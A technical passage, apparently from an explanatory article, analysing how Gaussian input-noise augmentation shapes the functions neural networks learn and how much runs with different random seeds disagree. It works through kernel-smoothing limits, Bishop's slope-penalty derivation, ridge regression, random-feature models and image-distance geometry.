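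Training must keep drawing new noise. If it uses only ten noisy copies of each example, the loss depends on f at a finite number of points, and a large network may fit them all. The noise then also makes runs differ, because each run fits different copies. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) analyses this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It models the trained network as constant within each small region of the input space, with a value equal to the average label of the training samples that fell there. Retraining draws different samples, so that average changes.

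Lastly, training must find the minimum. The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of f, but not as a function of the network's weights, so gradient descent may stop elsewhere. (Runs do not need to reach the same weights, since different weights can compute the same function.) Even where gradient descent cannot get stuck, the gradient towards the minimum can be very small. In the cubic example with σ = 0.05, the curve with c = 0.1 has an expected loss less than 0.0001 above the parabola's, although the two curves differ by 2.4 at x = 3.

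Diffusion models are a good test of these conditions because they train with almost the same loss. The input is a noisy image and the label is the clean original. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) states that this loss has a unique global minimum, with an explicit formula when the training set is finite. That formula is a weighted average of the training images, by the derivation above. When the noise is low, one weight dominates and the average is nearly a copy of one training image. A diffusion model that generates new images therefore cannot have reached this minimum, even though these models are often trained extensively.

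### Small noise and the nearest neighbour

The ratio of the weights of two training examples at squared distances r₁² and r₂² from x is

exp((r₂² − r₁²) / (2σ²)).

As σ shrinks, this grows without limit whenever the first example is even slightly closer, so the target approaches the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every input the label of the closest training example.

With images, one training point can receive nearly all the weight even when σ is not especially small, because squared distance is a sum over thousands of pixels. Two training images might lie at squared distances of 100 and 101 from a new photograph. At σ = 0.1, the closer one has e⁵⁰ times the weight of the other. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) proves a "winner-take-all" lemma that, under its assumptions about the data, nearly all the weight falls on a single training point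 once the number of dimensions is large.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, studied inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. They calculated the kernel width below which the number of training points contributing to each prediction drops abruptly from exponentially many to a few. For 485 million training points in 200 dimensions, with coordinates of typical size 1, their formula puts this width at σ ≈ 1.4, so the noise would have to be larger than the signal for many points to contribute. Real images are far less evenly spread, so this figure does not apply to them directly, but the values of σ used in practice are usually well below 1.

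They also found how much the smoothing reduces accuracy. If the correct answer depends on one feature of the input, measured from the centre of the sphere, the kernel estimate behaves as if that feature had been multiplied by a factor smaller than one. In the same example of 485 million points, the factor is at most 0.43, and reducing the noise further does not raise it. At σ ≈ 3.2 it is about 0.10. The number of training points needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so adding data is rarely a practical remedy.

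For small σ, the target is close to a step function, even though Gaussian noise is supposed to smooth the learned function. Between the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), its steepest slope is 1/(4σ²), or 25 for σ = 0.1, while a straight line through both points has a slope of 1. A network trained with this much noise is unlikely to learn the step, since only about one noisy input in 300,000 lands within 0.05 of the midpoint. On photographs, the target for small σ nearly copies the label of the nearest training image by pixel distance, which is often a picture of something else with a similar background. Networks do much better than that because they don't converge to the target. Convergence to a shared target therefore cannot fully explain how small noise affects them. An approximation that treats noise as a penalty on slope holds for small σ and is more useful in that case.

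The Nadaraya-Watson formula misses the training labels when its kernel is Gaussian, but not with every kernel. Bartlett and colleagues describe kernels whose weight becomes infinite at zero distance. With these kernels the formula passes through every training point and, given a suitable bandwidth, still predicts as well as any method can in the worst case. The fitted function looks like an ordinary smooth estimate with a narrow spike at each training point. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ cannot produce such spikes, because its density at the centre is finite.

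### Heavy noise and class averages

At the other extreme, the target becomes simple in a different way. Suppose that all inputs have the same length and that the C classes are equally common. For σ² much larger than the inner products between inputs, every weight is nearly equal, and expanding the exponentials to first order gives

f*_c(x) ≈ 1/C + x · (x̄_c − x̄) / (Cσ²),

where x̄_c is the average training input of class c and x̄ is the average of all training inputs. Choosing the class with the highest value means comparing x with one average image for each class.

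In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) reached this rule in a different way and tested it on real networks. They studied two kinds of corruption, each with a strength p between 0 and 1, that leave the labels correct. Replacement noise swaps each pixel, with probability p, for a random value. Additive noise turns an input x into (1 − p)x + pξ, where ξ is random. When ξ is Gaussian, this is equivalent to Gaussian data augmentation with σ = p/(1 − p), apart from an overall rescaling. On images whose pixels have a standard deviation of 1, p = 0.9 corresponds to σ = 9, which is far more noise than people normally add.

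Their derivation concerns networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network with squared error is equivalent to a type of kernel regression, whose kernel (the neural tangent kernel) measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. The prediction for a test input is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the corrupted training inputs, y for their labels, and Θ for the table of kernel values. The argument then goes as follows.

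1. In the first layer, the kernel depends only on the inner products between inputs. With d pixels, each inner product divided by d equals its average over the noise plus a random fluctuation of order 1/√d.
2. When p = 1 the inputs are pure noise. On average, every training example is then equally similar to every other, and exchanging any two changes nothing.
3. Just below p = 1, a small part of each image survives. This shifts the kernel value between the test input and each training example by an amount proportional to (1 − p) times the inner product of the two clean images.
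4. Every further layer multiplies these shifts by the same constant, because on average the layers treat all the training examples alike.
5. The inverse table removes what the classes have in common and leaves a sum over the examples of each class, which is proportional to the class average.

The resulting score for class c is

constant + A·√(N/(Cd))·ξ_c + B·(1 − p)·(N/C)·(1/d)·x · (x̄_c − x̄),

where N is the number of training examples and ξ_c is a random fluctuation caused by the noise. Apart from that fluctuation, the network picks the class whose average image best matches the test image. The depth of the network and its activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) affect only the constants A and B. The exact shape of the noise distribution doesn't matter either. One caveat concerns the sign of B. It cannot be negative if the images are normalised and the noise has unit variance,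 but in other settings it might be, and the rule would then pick the worst match.

To check the result, they trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). At p = 0.97, a version of the formula with two fitted constants matched the average scores almost exactly, for both additive Gaussian noise and replacement noise. With a third constant for the size of the fluctuations, the formula also reproduced the accuracy down to about p = 0.9. Below that, the networks were more accurate than the formula, and the gap widened as the noise decreased. Deeper networks and four different activation functions gave similar results.

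Class averages are crude, but they are surprisingly useful for classifying images in these datasets. In a separate experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained smaller networks, with three hidden layers of 128 units, on images with replacement noise and tested them on clean ones. Even when noise had replaced 80 per cent of the pixels in the training images, which people can hardly recognise, accuracy was about 70 per cent or higher on all three datasets, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The objects in these datasets are centred and similar in size, so their averages are much more informative than the average of many photographs of birds in varied poses would be.

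One experiment also added noise to the test images. On MNIST, the best level of training noise was about equal to the level of test noise. For any fixed level of training noise, accuracy was always highest on clean test images. When the level of test noise was unknown, training with p ≈ 0.65 gave the best average accuracy across all levels. Training noise therefore helped with inputs corrupted by the same kind of noise, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a gain on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

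### Spread between runs under heavy noise

The experiment with the smaller networks used 100 runs at each noise level, so it also shows how much accuracy varied between runs. The standard deviation was small for lightly corrupted training images, peaked at an intermediate noise level, and fell again as the images approached pure noise. At first sight, moderate noise seems to make runs less consistent and very heavy noise seems to make them more consistent.

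Tahmassebpur and colleagues explain the peak with a simple model. If a run has probability m of classifying an image correctly, the variance of the outcome is m(1 − m), which is largest when m is one half. More noise steadily lowers m from near 1 towards 0.1, so the variance rises and then falls. The model describes only a single image and leaves out whether a run's mistakes tend to occur together, which also affects how much the run's accuracy over thousands of images varies.

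Near pure noise, the spread of accuracy between runs falls because every run ends up equally bad, but churn, the share of images on which two runs disagree, keeps rising. Suppose that every image has the same probability m of being classified correctly, that runs are independent, and that mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Two runs then disagree on a share 1 − m² − (1 − m)²/9 of the images, which is 19 per cent for m = 0.9, 72 per cent for m = 0.5 and 90 per cent for m = 0.1.

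The experiment does not isolate the effect of the random seed, because each of the 100 runs had its own corrupted copy of the training set as well as its own seed. The spread across runs therefore combines the effect of the noise draw with that of the starting weights and data order. In the tests of the theory, the researchers averaged the scores of ten networks with different starting weights for each corrupted dataset, which removes most of the effect of initialisation and leaves that of the noise. They did not report results for a fixed noise draw with varying starting weights.

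More importantly, each image kept the same noise throughout training in both experiments. This breaks the condition of unlimited noise, and in effect the runs trained on different datasets. Gaussian data augmentation redraws the noise each time an image is used, which should act much like having more training examples. In the formula for the class scores, the part that depends on the class averages grows like N and the fluctuation only like √N, so fresh noise should make the fluctuation matter less and bring the runs closer together. Tahmassebpur and colleagues did redraw the noise in the experiment with corrupted test images, training 20 networks at each level, but they report average accuracy and not how often the predictions differed.

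## Small noise as a penalty on slope, and its effect on seed-dependence

Networks trained with small noise stop well short of the noise-averaged target, so a local calculation describes them better. Training with small Gaussian noise is approximately the same as training without noise on a loss with an extra term that grows with the squared slope of the learned function at the training points. In a linear model, this term eventually removes the effect of the starting weights, but much less is certain about deep networks.

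### Deriving the penalty

Take one training example with input x and label y, and a network f with a single output. Bishop's calculation then has four steps.

1. Write r = f(x) − y for the error on the clean input, ∇f for the list of slopes of f along each input coordinate, and H for the table of its second derivatives.
2. For small σ, approximate the output on the noisy input by f(x + σε) ≈ f(x) + σ ε·∇f + ½σ² εᵀHε.
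3. Subtract y, square, and keep the terms up to σ². This gives r² + 2rσ ε·∇f + σ²(ε·∇f)² + rσ² εᵀHε.
4. Average over the noise. The coordinates of ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so ε·∇f averages to zero, (ε·∇f)² to ‖∇f‖², and εᵀHε to ∇²f, the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinates.

The expected squared error with noise is therefore

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)∇²f(x),

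plus terms of order σ⁴ and higher. For f(x) = x² and the training point (1, 1), the slope is 2 and the error is zero, so the formula gives 4σ². The exact value is 4σ² + 3σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 these are 0.0400 and 0.0403.

The expected noisy loss is exactly the squared error of the average output over the noise cloud, plus the variance of the output within the cloud. A steep function varies a lot within the cloud, which gives the slope term. A curved function's average over the cloud differs from its value at the centre by about ½σ²∇²f, which gives the curvature term.

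Bishop points out that the curvature term can be negative and that the approximate loss has no lower bound, so training on it directly would be a bad idea. The approximation causes this problem, since the true noisy loss is an average of squares and cannot fall below zero.

How small σ must be for the slope penalty to approximate the effect of the noise depends on the network. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, relate Gaussian noise to the heat equation and show that the approximation's accuracy depends on how smooth the network is everywhere. Suppose a network has learned f(x) = sin(ωx) and fits its training labels exactly. Averaged over x, the slope penalty is σ²ω²/2, while the actual increase in mean squared error from the noise is 1 − exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.1, both are about 0.005 for ω = 1, but for ω = 100 the penalty is 50 and the actual increase is about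 1. The approximation is therefore good only when the function changes little over a distance of σ.

### When the curvature term drops out

Bishop removes the curvature term by assuming unlimited data. The function that minimises the noisy loss then differs from the average label at each input by an amount of order σ². Individual labels may still lie far from f(x), but the error f(x) − y, averaged over the labels that occur at x, is also of order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴. To this order, the losses with and without the curvature term have the same minimiser, but they can differ before training reaches it.

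With limited data, the term is small if the network fits the training points, because f(x) − y is then close to zero at each of them. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) uses this argument. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn that the term may not cancel. If the network's predictions are too high or too low on average, the term may reward strong curvature and interfere with training.

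The term also disappears if the function has no curvature. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, as *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes. But non-negligible noise pushes some inputs across a kink, and the formula omits the abrupt change in slope there.

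Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. For two classes, let a be the network's score and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) the probability it gives to the first class. Bishop's penalty then becomes

½σ² p(1 − p)‖∇a‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the noise has little effect on slopes where the network is confident.

*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds artefact noise to brain recordings, gives two conditions under which only the slope penalty remains in a classifier: the network is locally linear, or its probabilities nearly equal the labels. The second condition does not ensure that the slope penalty dominates, because the slope and curvature terms shrink together as the network becomes confident. In the two-class case, the curvature term is ½σ²(p − y)∇²a. For a correct prediction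 with p = 0.99, the factor p − y is about 0.01 in size, as is the corresponding factor in the slope term.

### Tikhonov regularisation, and where the penalty acts

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the training loss to rule out unwanted solutions. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared size of a function or its derivatives, and its classic use is in problems where the data do not determine a unique answer. For a function of one input, Bishop writes the penalty as

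Σ_r ∫ h_r(x) (dʳf/dxʳ)² dx,

where each weight h_r(x) sets how strongly the r-th derivative counts at x. Training with small noise corresponds to a penalty on the first derivative alone, with weight σ² times the density of the training inputs. For n training examples it is

(σ²/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

The penalty applies only at the training points, whereas ordinary regularisation, as Reed and Marks note, usually penalises the slope everywhere. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) describes the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of regularisation.

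The difference matters for seeds. The classical result that Bishop cites, which guarantees a unique minimiser, requires the weight on the highest derivative to be positive everywhere. With a finite training set, the weight is zero almost everywhere, so the guarantee is lost. Take the training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the functions

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ + c·x²(1 − x)².

For every c, the function passes through both points and is flat at both, so its training error and slope penalty are zero. But two runs with c = 0 and c = 1 differ by 0.06 at x = 0.5 and by 36 at x = 3. Their full noisy losses would still differ in the higher-order terms, but those are tiny for small σ. Rifai and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, a narrow spike that is flat at its tip, where the training point is, and nearly vertical on either side.

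Real networks cannot easily be flat at every training point and vary sharply in between, and noise does smooth them in practice. Reed and Marks trained a network with 671 weights on 31 points in the plane. Without noise, the boundary between the two classes was very convoluted. When they added noise with σ = 0.1 and kept the starting weights and amount of training the same, the boundary was much smoother. They show only one pair of networks, so their result doesn't tell us whether noise makes networks trained from different seeds agree more.

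### Linear models and ridge regression

A linear model f(x) = w·x has the same slope, w, at every input, so a penalty at the training points constrains the function everywhere. Its second derivatives are zero, and the expansion stops after the slope term. The expected noisy loss is

(w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

for every σ, large or small. Statisticians call the minimisation of this loss ridge regression. The equality is exact when the noise is averaged over all its possible values, which fresh draws at every step approach over time.

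In *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, Hanin and Sun (2020) studied how input noise affects the starting weights when a model has more input dimensions than training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. Without noise, any part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs therefore stays as the seed set it throughout training. With 100 examples in 400 dimensions, the weights stay fixed along 300 directions. Noise makes the training inputs vary in every direction, so gradient descent can change the weights in every direction, and on average it shrinks the part that would have stayed fixed towards zero.

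### Two cues and a random start

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Every training input is x = y·(1, 0.1), where the label y is either 1 or −1. Both coordinates predict the label perfectly in the training data, but the first is a strong cue and the second, which is ten times smaller, is a weak one. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the seed determines the starting weights, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

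The test input, (1, −1), is far from the training data and off the line that contains all the training inputs. The first cue indicates the label 1, and the second, at ten times its usual strength, indicates −1.

Without noise, the training loss is (w₁ + 0.1w₂ − 1)², which is zero for every pair of weights on a line. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (1, 0.1), until they reach that line, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The final prediction for the test input is

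0.9/1.01 + (1.1/√1.01)·z ≈ 0.89 + 1.09z,

where z is that unchanged part of the starting weights, a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Predictions across runs are thus 0.89 ± 1.09. They are negative when z is below −0.81, so about one run in five gives the opposite class. All these runs fit the training data perfectly.

With noise, the loss is (w₁ + 0.1w₂ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²). It has a single minimum, at

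w = (1, 0.1) / (1.01 + σ²).

For σ = 0.1 the weights are (0.980, 0.098), and every run converges to the prediction 0.9/1.02 ≈ 0.88, whatever the seed. The noise also adds a small bias, making the output on the training inputs 0.99 instead of 1.

The gain from noise is smaller on less unusual inputs. For (1, −0.1), where the cues conflict but the weak one keeps its usual strength, networks trained without noise predict 0.98 ± 0.20, and almost none give the opposite class.

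In a linear model, a simpler remedy is to start every run with all weights at zero. The runs then have no random part to preserve, and without noise they all predict 0.89. Hanin and Sun acknowledge this but point out that more general models may not have such a convenient starting point. In a network with hidden layers, setting every weight to zero usually stops gradient descent from making progress.

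### How long the seed lasts

At each step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the average effect of the noise is to multiply the leftover part of the starting weights by

1 − 2ησ².

For η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this factor is 0.998, which gives a half-life of about 350 steps. The training error falls much faster. The part of the weights that affects it gets about 20% closer to the optimum at each step, so its distance halves about every three steps. Someone who stops training when the loss levels off, after perhaps 30 steps, will therefore see hardly any benefit from the noise. The table gives the mean prediction for the test input (1, −1) and its spread across starting weights.

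| Training steps | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.89 ± 1.09 | 0.89 ± 1.09 | 0.88 ± 1.03 |
| 350 | 0.89 ± 1.09 | 0.89 ± 1.09 | 0.88 ± 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 ± 1.09 | 0.89 ± 1.07 | 0.88 ± 0.15 |
| 3,500 | 0.89 ± 1.09 | 0.89 ± 1.02 | 0.88 ± 0.00 |

The half-life is proportional to 1/σ², so making the noise ten times smaller makes the half-life a hundred times longer. At σ = 0.01 it is about 35,000 steps. The expected loss has a unique minimum for any positive σ, but with tiny noise a training run of ordinary length ends long before reaching it.

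The noise draws also add some variation. If each step uses both training examples with fresh noise, runs with σ = 0.1 keep fluctuating around 0.88 by about 0.03. This fluctuation is small compared with 1.09 and disappears if the learning rate gradually falls to zero.

Lowering the learning rate η or the noise variance σ² too soon preserves the effect of the seed. The fraction of the starting weights that remains after training is roughly exp(−2Σησ²), where the sum runs over the training steps. Hanin and Sun analysed schedules in which both η and σ² shrink towards zero, so that the noise doesn't bias the final model. They prove that if Σησ² grows without limit while Ση²σ² stays finite, the weights converge to the smallest ones that fit the data, whatever the starting weights. The first condition is also necessary for the average weights to converge there.

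They tested this on 100 simulated examples in 400 dimensions. With no noise, or with a noise variance that fell exponentially, the training error went to zero but the leftover part of the starting weights did not. In the exponential case, the formula above implies that more than half of it would remain however long training went on. Constant noise removed the leftover part but kept the training error above its minimum. Both went to zero only when the noise faded slowly, as a power of the number of steps.

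### The preference for large cues

In the two-cue example, every run trained with noise follows the first cue because it is larger, although nothing in the labels makes it the better one. The first cue has size 1, so the model needs a weight of 1 to produce an output of 1 from it alone, at a penalty of σ². The second has size 0.1, so the model would need a weight of 10, at a penalty of 100σ². Noise with σ = 0.1 is small compared with the first cue but as large as the second. The best compromise between fit and penalty gives the first cue ten times the weight of the second, so the first contributes a hundred times as much to the output on the training inputs.

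If the first coordinate measures a shortcut, such as the colour of the background behind a bird, all runs trained with noise will agree on the shortcut. Without noise, about a fifth of the runs gave the opposite class on the test input. That class would have been correct in this case, so adding noise would have made all the runs agree on the wrong class.

The preference also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we record the second cue in units ten times smaller, so that its values are ten times larger. The training inputs become y·(1, 1), and the same test case becomes (1, −10). With σ = 0.1, both weights are now 0.498 and every run predicts −4.5. The runs now agree on the opposite class, even though the physical situation and the labels have not changed. Adding equal noise to every coordinate amounts to assuming that a change of a given numerical size matters equally little in each.

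Someone who knows which cue is the shortcut can put more noise on it. With different noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the penalty becomes σ₁²w₁² + σ₂²w₂². In the original units, σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1 lead to weights of 0.67 and 1.67, and every run predicts −1. *Shortcut Invariance* applies this idea to networks. It separates an image into underlying features and concentrates the noise on those that look like shortcuts. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* similarly penalises sensitivity most in the directions where artefacts vary most. Both methods need more information about the cues than the labels supply.

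Input noise may affect which features a network picks up as well as how much weight each one receives. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses the gradient that updates a network's inner weights, in which a few directions stand out. Input noise with a variance of 0.25 restored one such direction that had been suppressed, and weakened another relative to it. The analysis does not cover predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

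### Networks with a fixed first layer

The closest extension of the ridge result to networks concerns random-feature models. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random initial values while training adjusts only the output weights. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) added ℓ noisy copies of each training input and analyzed the effect of increasing ℓ.

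In the limit, training on the noisy copies is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a modified activation function and an extra penalty on the output weights w of the form

½ wᵀ(a·FᵀF + b·I)w,

where F contains the first-layer weights and I is the identity matrix. The numbers a and b depend on the activation function and the noise. The part with FᵀF is the squared slope of the linear part of the function. The part with I is an ordinary ridge penalty, which comes from the nonlinear part. Whenever the activation is nonlinear, b is positive, so there is one best set of output weights and their starting values make no difference in the end.

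The first layer is still random, though, so two runs with different seeds have different values of F and therefore different best functions. Dhifallah and Lu show that the average test error approaches a predictable value as the model grows, but this result is about accuracy, not whether two runs agree on a given input.

Their result assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the numbers of examples, dimensions and features all grow in proportion. It also relies on a conjecture that the nonlinear features behave like suitably matched Gaussian ones. They support the conjecture with simulations, in which 180 noisy copies per example performed almost as well as the limit of infinitely many. The simulations also show that a finite number of copies can fail, with test error peaking where the number of features roughly equals the total number of noisy copies. At that point the model is just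 large enough to fit every copy exactly.

### Deep networks and high frequencies

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the expansion to networks with many layers. They add noise to the input and to the output of every hidden layer. For squared error, with the loss defined as half the squared difference, the main penalty is

½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²,

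where σₖ is the noise level at layer k and Jₖ contains the slopes of the network's output with respect to that layer. Gaussian data augmentation is the case with noise at layer 0, the input, and nowhere else.

They then rewrite the penalty in terms of frequencies. Any reasonable function is a sum of slow and fast waves. A wave sin(ωx) has an average squared slope of ω²/2, so a wave with ten times the frequency and the same height has a hundred times the penalty. Noise therefore discourages rapid oscillation most strongly. If runs from different seeds differ mainly in such oscillations, noise should bring them closer together. But if they differ in slow trends, the frequency argument gives little reason to expect this. The runs in the two-cue example have no oscillations and differ only in their tilt.

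To test the theory, they trained six-layer networks on sums of sine waves, with and without noise of variance 0.1 in each layer. The networks with noise learned functions with less high-frequency content. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of the small-noise approximation, because the noise on the input alone had a standard deviation of 0.32, enough to completely blur even the slowest wave in the data, which had a period of 0.2. More convincingly, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks trained with the explicit penalty had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise.

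The theorem for deep networks expands the loss to split the expected effect of the noise into the slope penalty and a remainder. It assumes a network with derivatives of every order, which excludes ReLU networks. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues do not prove that the remainder is small, but they estimated it in networks with 256 units per layer and found it smaller than the penalty for 250 sets of starting weights and during the first 100 training steps. The theorem also does not imply that different runs reach the same function, because the penalised loss of a deep network can still have many minima and the seed can determine which one a run reaches.

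### The randomness that the penalty leaves out

The penalty describes the average effect of the noise, but each training step uses only one or a few random draws. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* that the difference between the actual gradient and its average is not Gaussian, even though the added noise is. In the linear model, this happens because the gradient is 2(w·x − y)x, so noise in x enters both factors. Products of Gaussian numbers take extreme values more often than Gaussian numbers do, and their distribution can be lopsided.

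In their experiments, this randomness made networks worse. When they averaged the loss over 16 noise draws at each step, networks fitted the training data better than with one draw, and performance improved gradually with more draws. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with the explicit penalty consistently had lower test loss than those trained with actual noise of variance 0.1.

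Their theory of the effect is less secure than the experiments. For additive noise, they prove that the probability of extreme gradients falls at least exponentially with size, which implies a finite variance. They then model the gradients with a family of distributions whose variance is infinite, because these fit the observed training better than a Gaussian does. Within that model, they derive an upper limit on how far from the minimum of the loss training can settle. This limit can be very large, but the actual distance may still be small.

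The harm may also be small when the noise is weak and added only to the input. On MNIST, Rifai and colleagues measured a test error of 1.82 per cent for an ordinary network, 1.33 with input noise and 1.31 with an explicit slope penalty. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, both methods reached 4.85 per cent, compared with 5.74 for the ordinary network. Noise and the penalty had nearly the same effect in these tests, which is consistent with Bishop's derivation. Neither study compared the predictions of different seeds.

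### Leftover starting weights in deep networks

In the linear model, the seed affects the result only because part of the starting weights survives training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in deep networks, using weight decay instead of input noise. They trained nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall size of the starting weights. With a low learning rate and plain gradient descent on small batches, test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for small starting weights to 58.6 per cent for large ones, although every setting reached at least 99.5 per cent on the training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference.

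Weight decay erased this dependence once λΣη, the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates, was large enough. In a linear model, the share of the starting weights that remains is exp(−λΣη), the same as the result for noise with λ in place of 2σ². The gap in accuracy between starting sizes was still 17.4 percentage points when λΣη was about 0.9, but was below one point when it was about 4.7. The linear formula predicts that 39 per cent and 1 per cent of the starting weights would remain at these values, so it gives roughly the right time scale. Das and colleagues present the formula as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about deep networks.

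These results do not transfer directly to input noise, because weight decay acts on the weights and noise acts on the function. In the smallest two-layer network, f(x) = abx, weight decay shrinks the difference a² − b² towards zero. Input noise adds the penalty σ²a²b², which depends only on ab, so gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged. That difference does not affect the output, so it would not make two runs disagree. In a deeper nonlinear network, however, the weights can also keep traces of their initial values that affect the output on unfamiliar inputs but not the slope at the training points. Small noise would have little influence on those traces.

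Larger networks may be less affected by their starting weights, even without noise. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) proves that the variance in a prediction due to the starting weights is at most a constant times L²/N, where N is the number of weights and L is the largest rate at which the prediction can change with the weights. The proof requires starting weights with variance 1/N and some assumptions about how training proceeds. The slope penalty reduces sensitivity to the inputs rather than to the weights, so adding noise does not necessarily lower this limit.

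Leftover starting weights are probably not the main reason deep networks disagree. Summers and Dinneen found that training also amplifies tiny changes to a single weight, which the ridge argument does not cover. Jordan's version of the experiment, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, shows that this amplification takes time. When he multiplied one weight by 1.001, networks with the same seed disagreed much less after short training than networks with different seeds. After 128 passes through the data, they disagreed almost as much (on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for different seeds).

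## How far from the training data the effect reaches

The noise-averaged target and the slope penalty both describe the learned function at the inputs used in training, which by definition exclude out-of-distribution inputs. With photographs, small Gaussian noise shapes the function in a thin region around each training image and covers almost none of the space between images. Farther out, the noise can affect the function only indirectly, through the function's shape at the edge of the data.

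### The shell of noisy inputs

In one dimension, most noisy copies of a point lie close to it. In many dimensions almost none do. The squared length of the noise vector ε is a sum of d squared Gaussian numbers, with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the length of the added noise σε is close to

σ√d,

with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, whatever the value of d. At σ = 0.1 this gives 2.80 ± 0.07 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and 5.54 ± 0.07 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values. The noisy copies of an image therefore form a thin shell around it. Their density is still highest at the centre, but there is so little volume near the centre that practically no copy lands there. Oddly, a network trained this way never receives a clean image. It can still do well on clean images if its function is nearly linear across the shell, because the value of a linear function at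 the centre equals its average over the shell.

Distances between images of different classes help show how large 5.5 is. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured these distances in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, using 10,000 images from each dataset and pixel values from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise at σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
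| Smallest distance between images of different classes | 3.03 | 3.61 |
| Typical movement towards one particular other image at σ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Gaussian noise almost never moves a CIFAR-10 image halfway towards the nearest image of another class, even though the noise is longer than the distance between the two images. The component of the noise along any fixed direction is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. To get halfway to an image 3.61 away, this component would have to be 1.8, or eighteen standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷². By Pythagoras, a noisy copy is about 6.6 from that neighbour and only 5.5 from its original.

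Most pairs of images are much further apart. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the typical distance between two random images is roughly 0.25 × √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 19.6. Over 200 passes through the data, the noisy copy that moves furthest towards a given other image typically covers a distance of only 0.27. The other copies differ from the original in directions unrelated to that image, and the space between the two images stays empty.

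### Close to the data

*Noise, Neural Networks, and Flow-Matching*, a 2024 post on the Orange Duck blog, shows the effect near the training data by fitting a five-layer network of 256 hidden units to a handful of made-up one-dimensional points. Without noise, the curve has extra bumps between the points. With Gaussian noise on the inputs, it is nearly flat around each point and shifts to the next level between points, much like a nearest-neighbour fit, a result the post calls "uglier". With too much noise, the curve blurs towards the average of neighbouring labels.

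The demonstration agrees with both the noise-averaged target and the slope penalty. It shows single fits, judged by eye, and does not compare seeds.

For a classifier, a flatter function matters most near a decision boundary, where the two highest-scoring classes tie. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how close these boundaries are to 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the predicted class, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to 50 directions.

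In an ordinarily trained 50-layer network, a change of length 0.25 in the worst direction cut accuracy from 95 to 2 per cent. A change of the same length in the tenth direction cut it to 10 per cent. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) also found that CIFAR-10 images were close to the boundary. In classifiers trained to separate two classes, worst-case changes succeeded on 79 per cent of test images on average.

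Random noise of length 5.5 is 22 times longer than 0.25, but whether it crosses the boundary depends on the boundary's shape. Two simple cases show how much:

- If the boundary is a flat wall 0.25 away, only the component of the noise towards the wall counts. At σ = 0.1 it has to exceed 2.5 standard deviations, which happens for 0.6 per cent of noisy copies. In a typical random direction, the wall is about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14 away.
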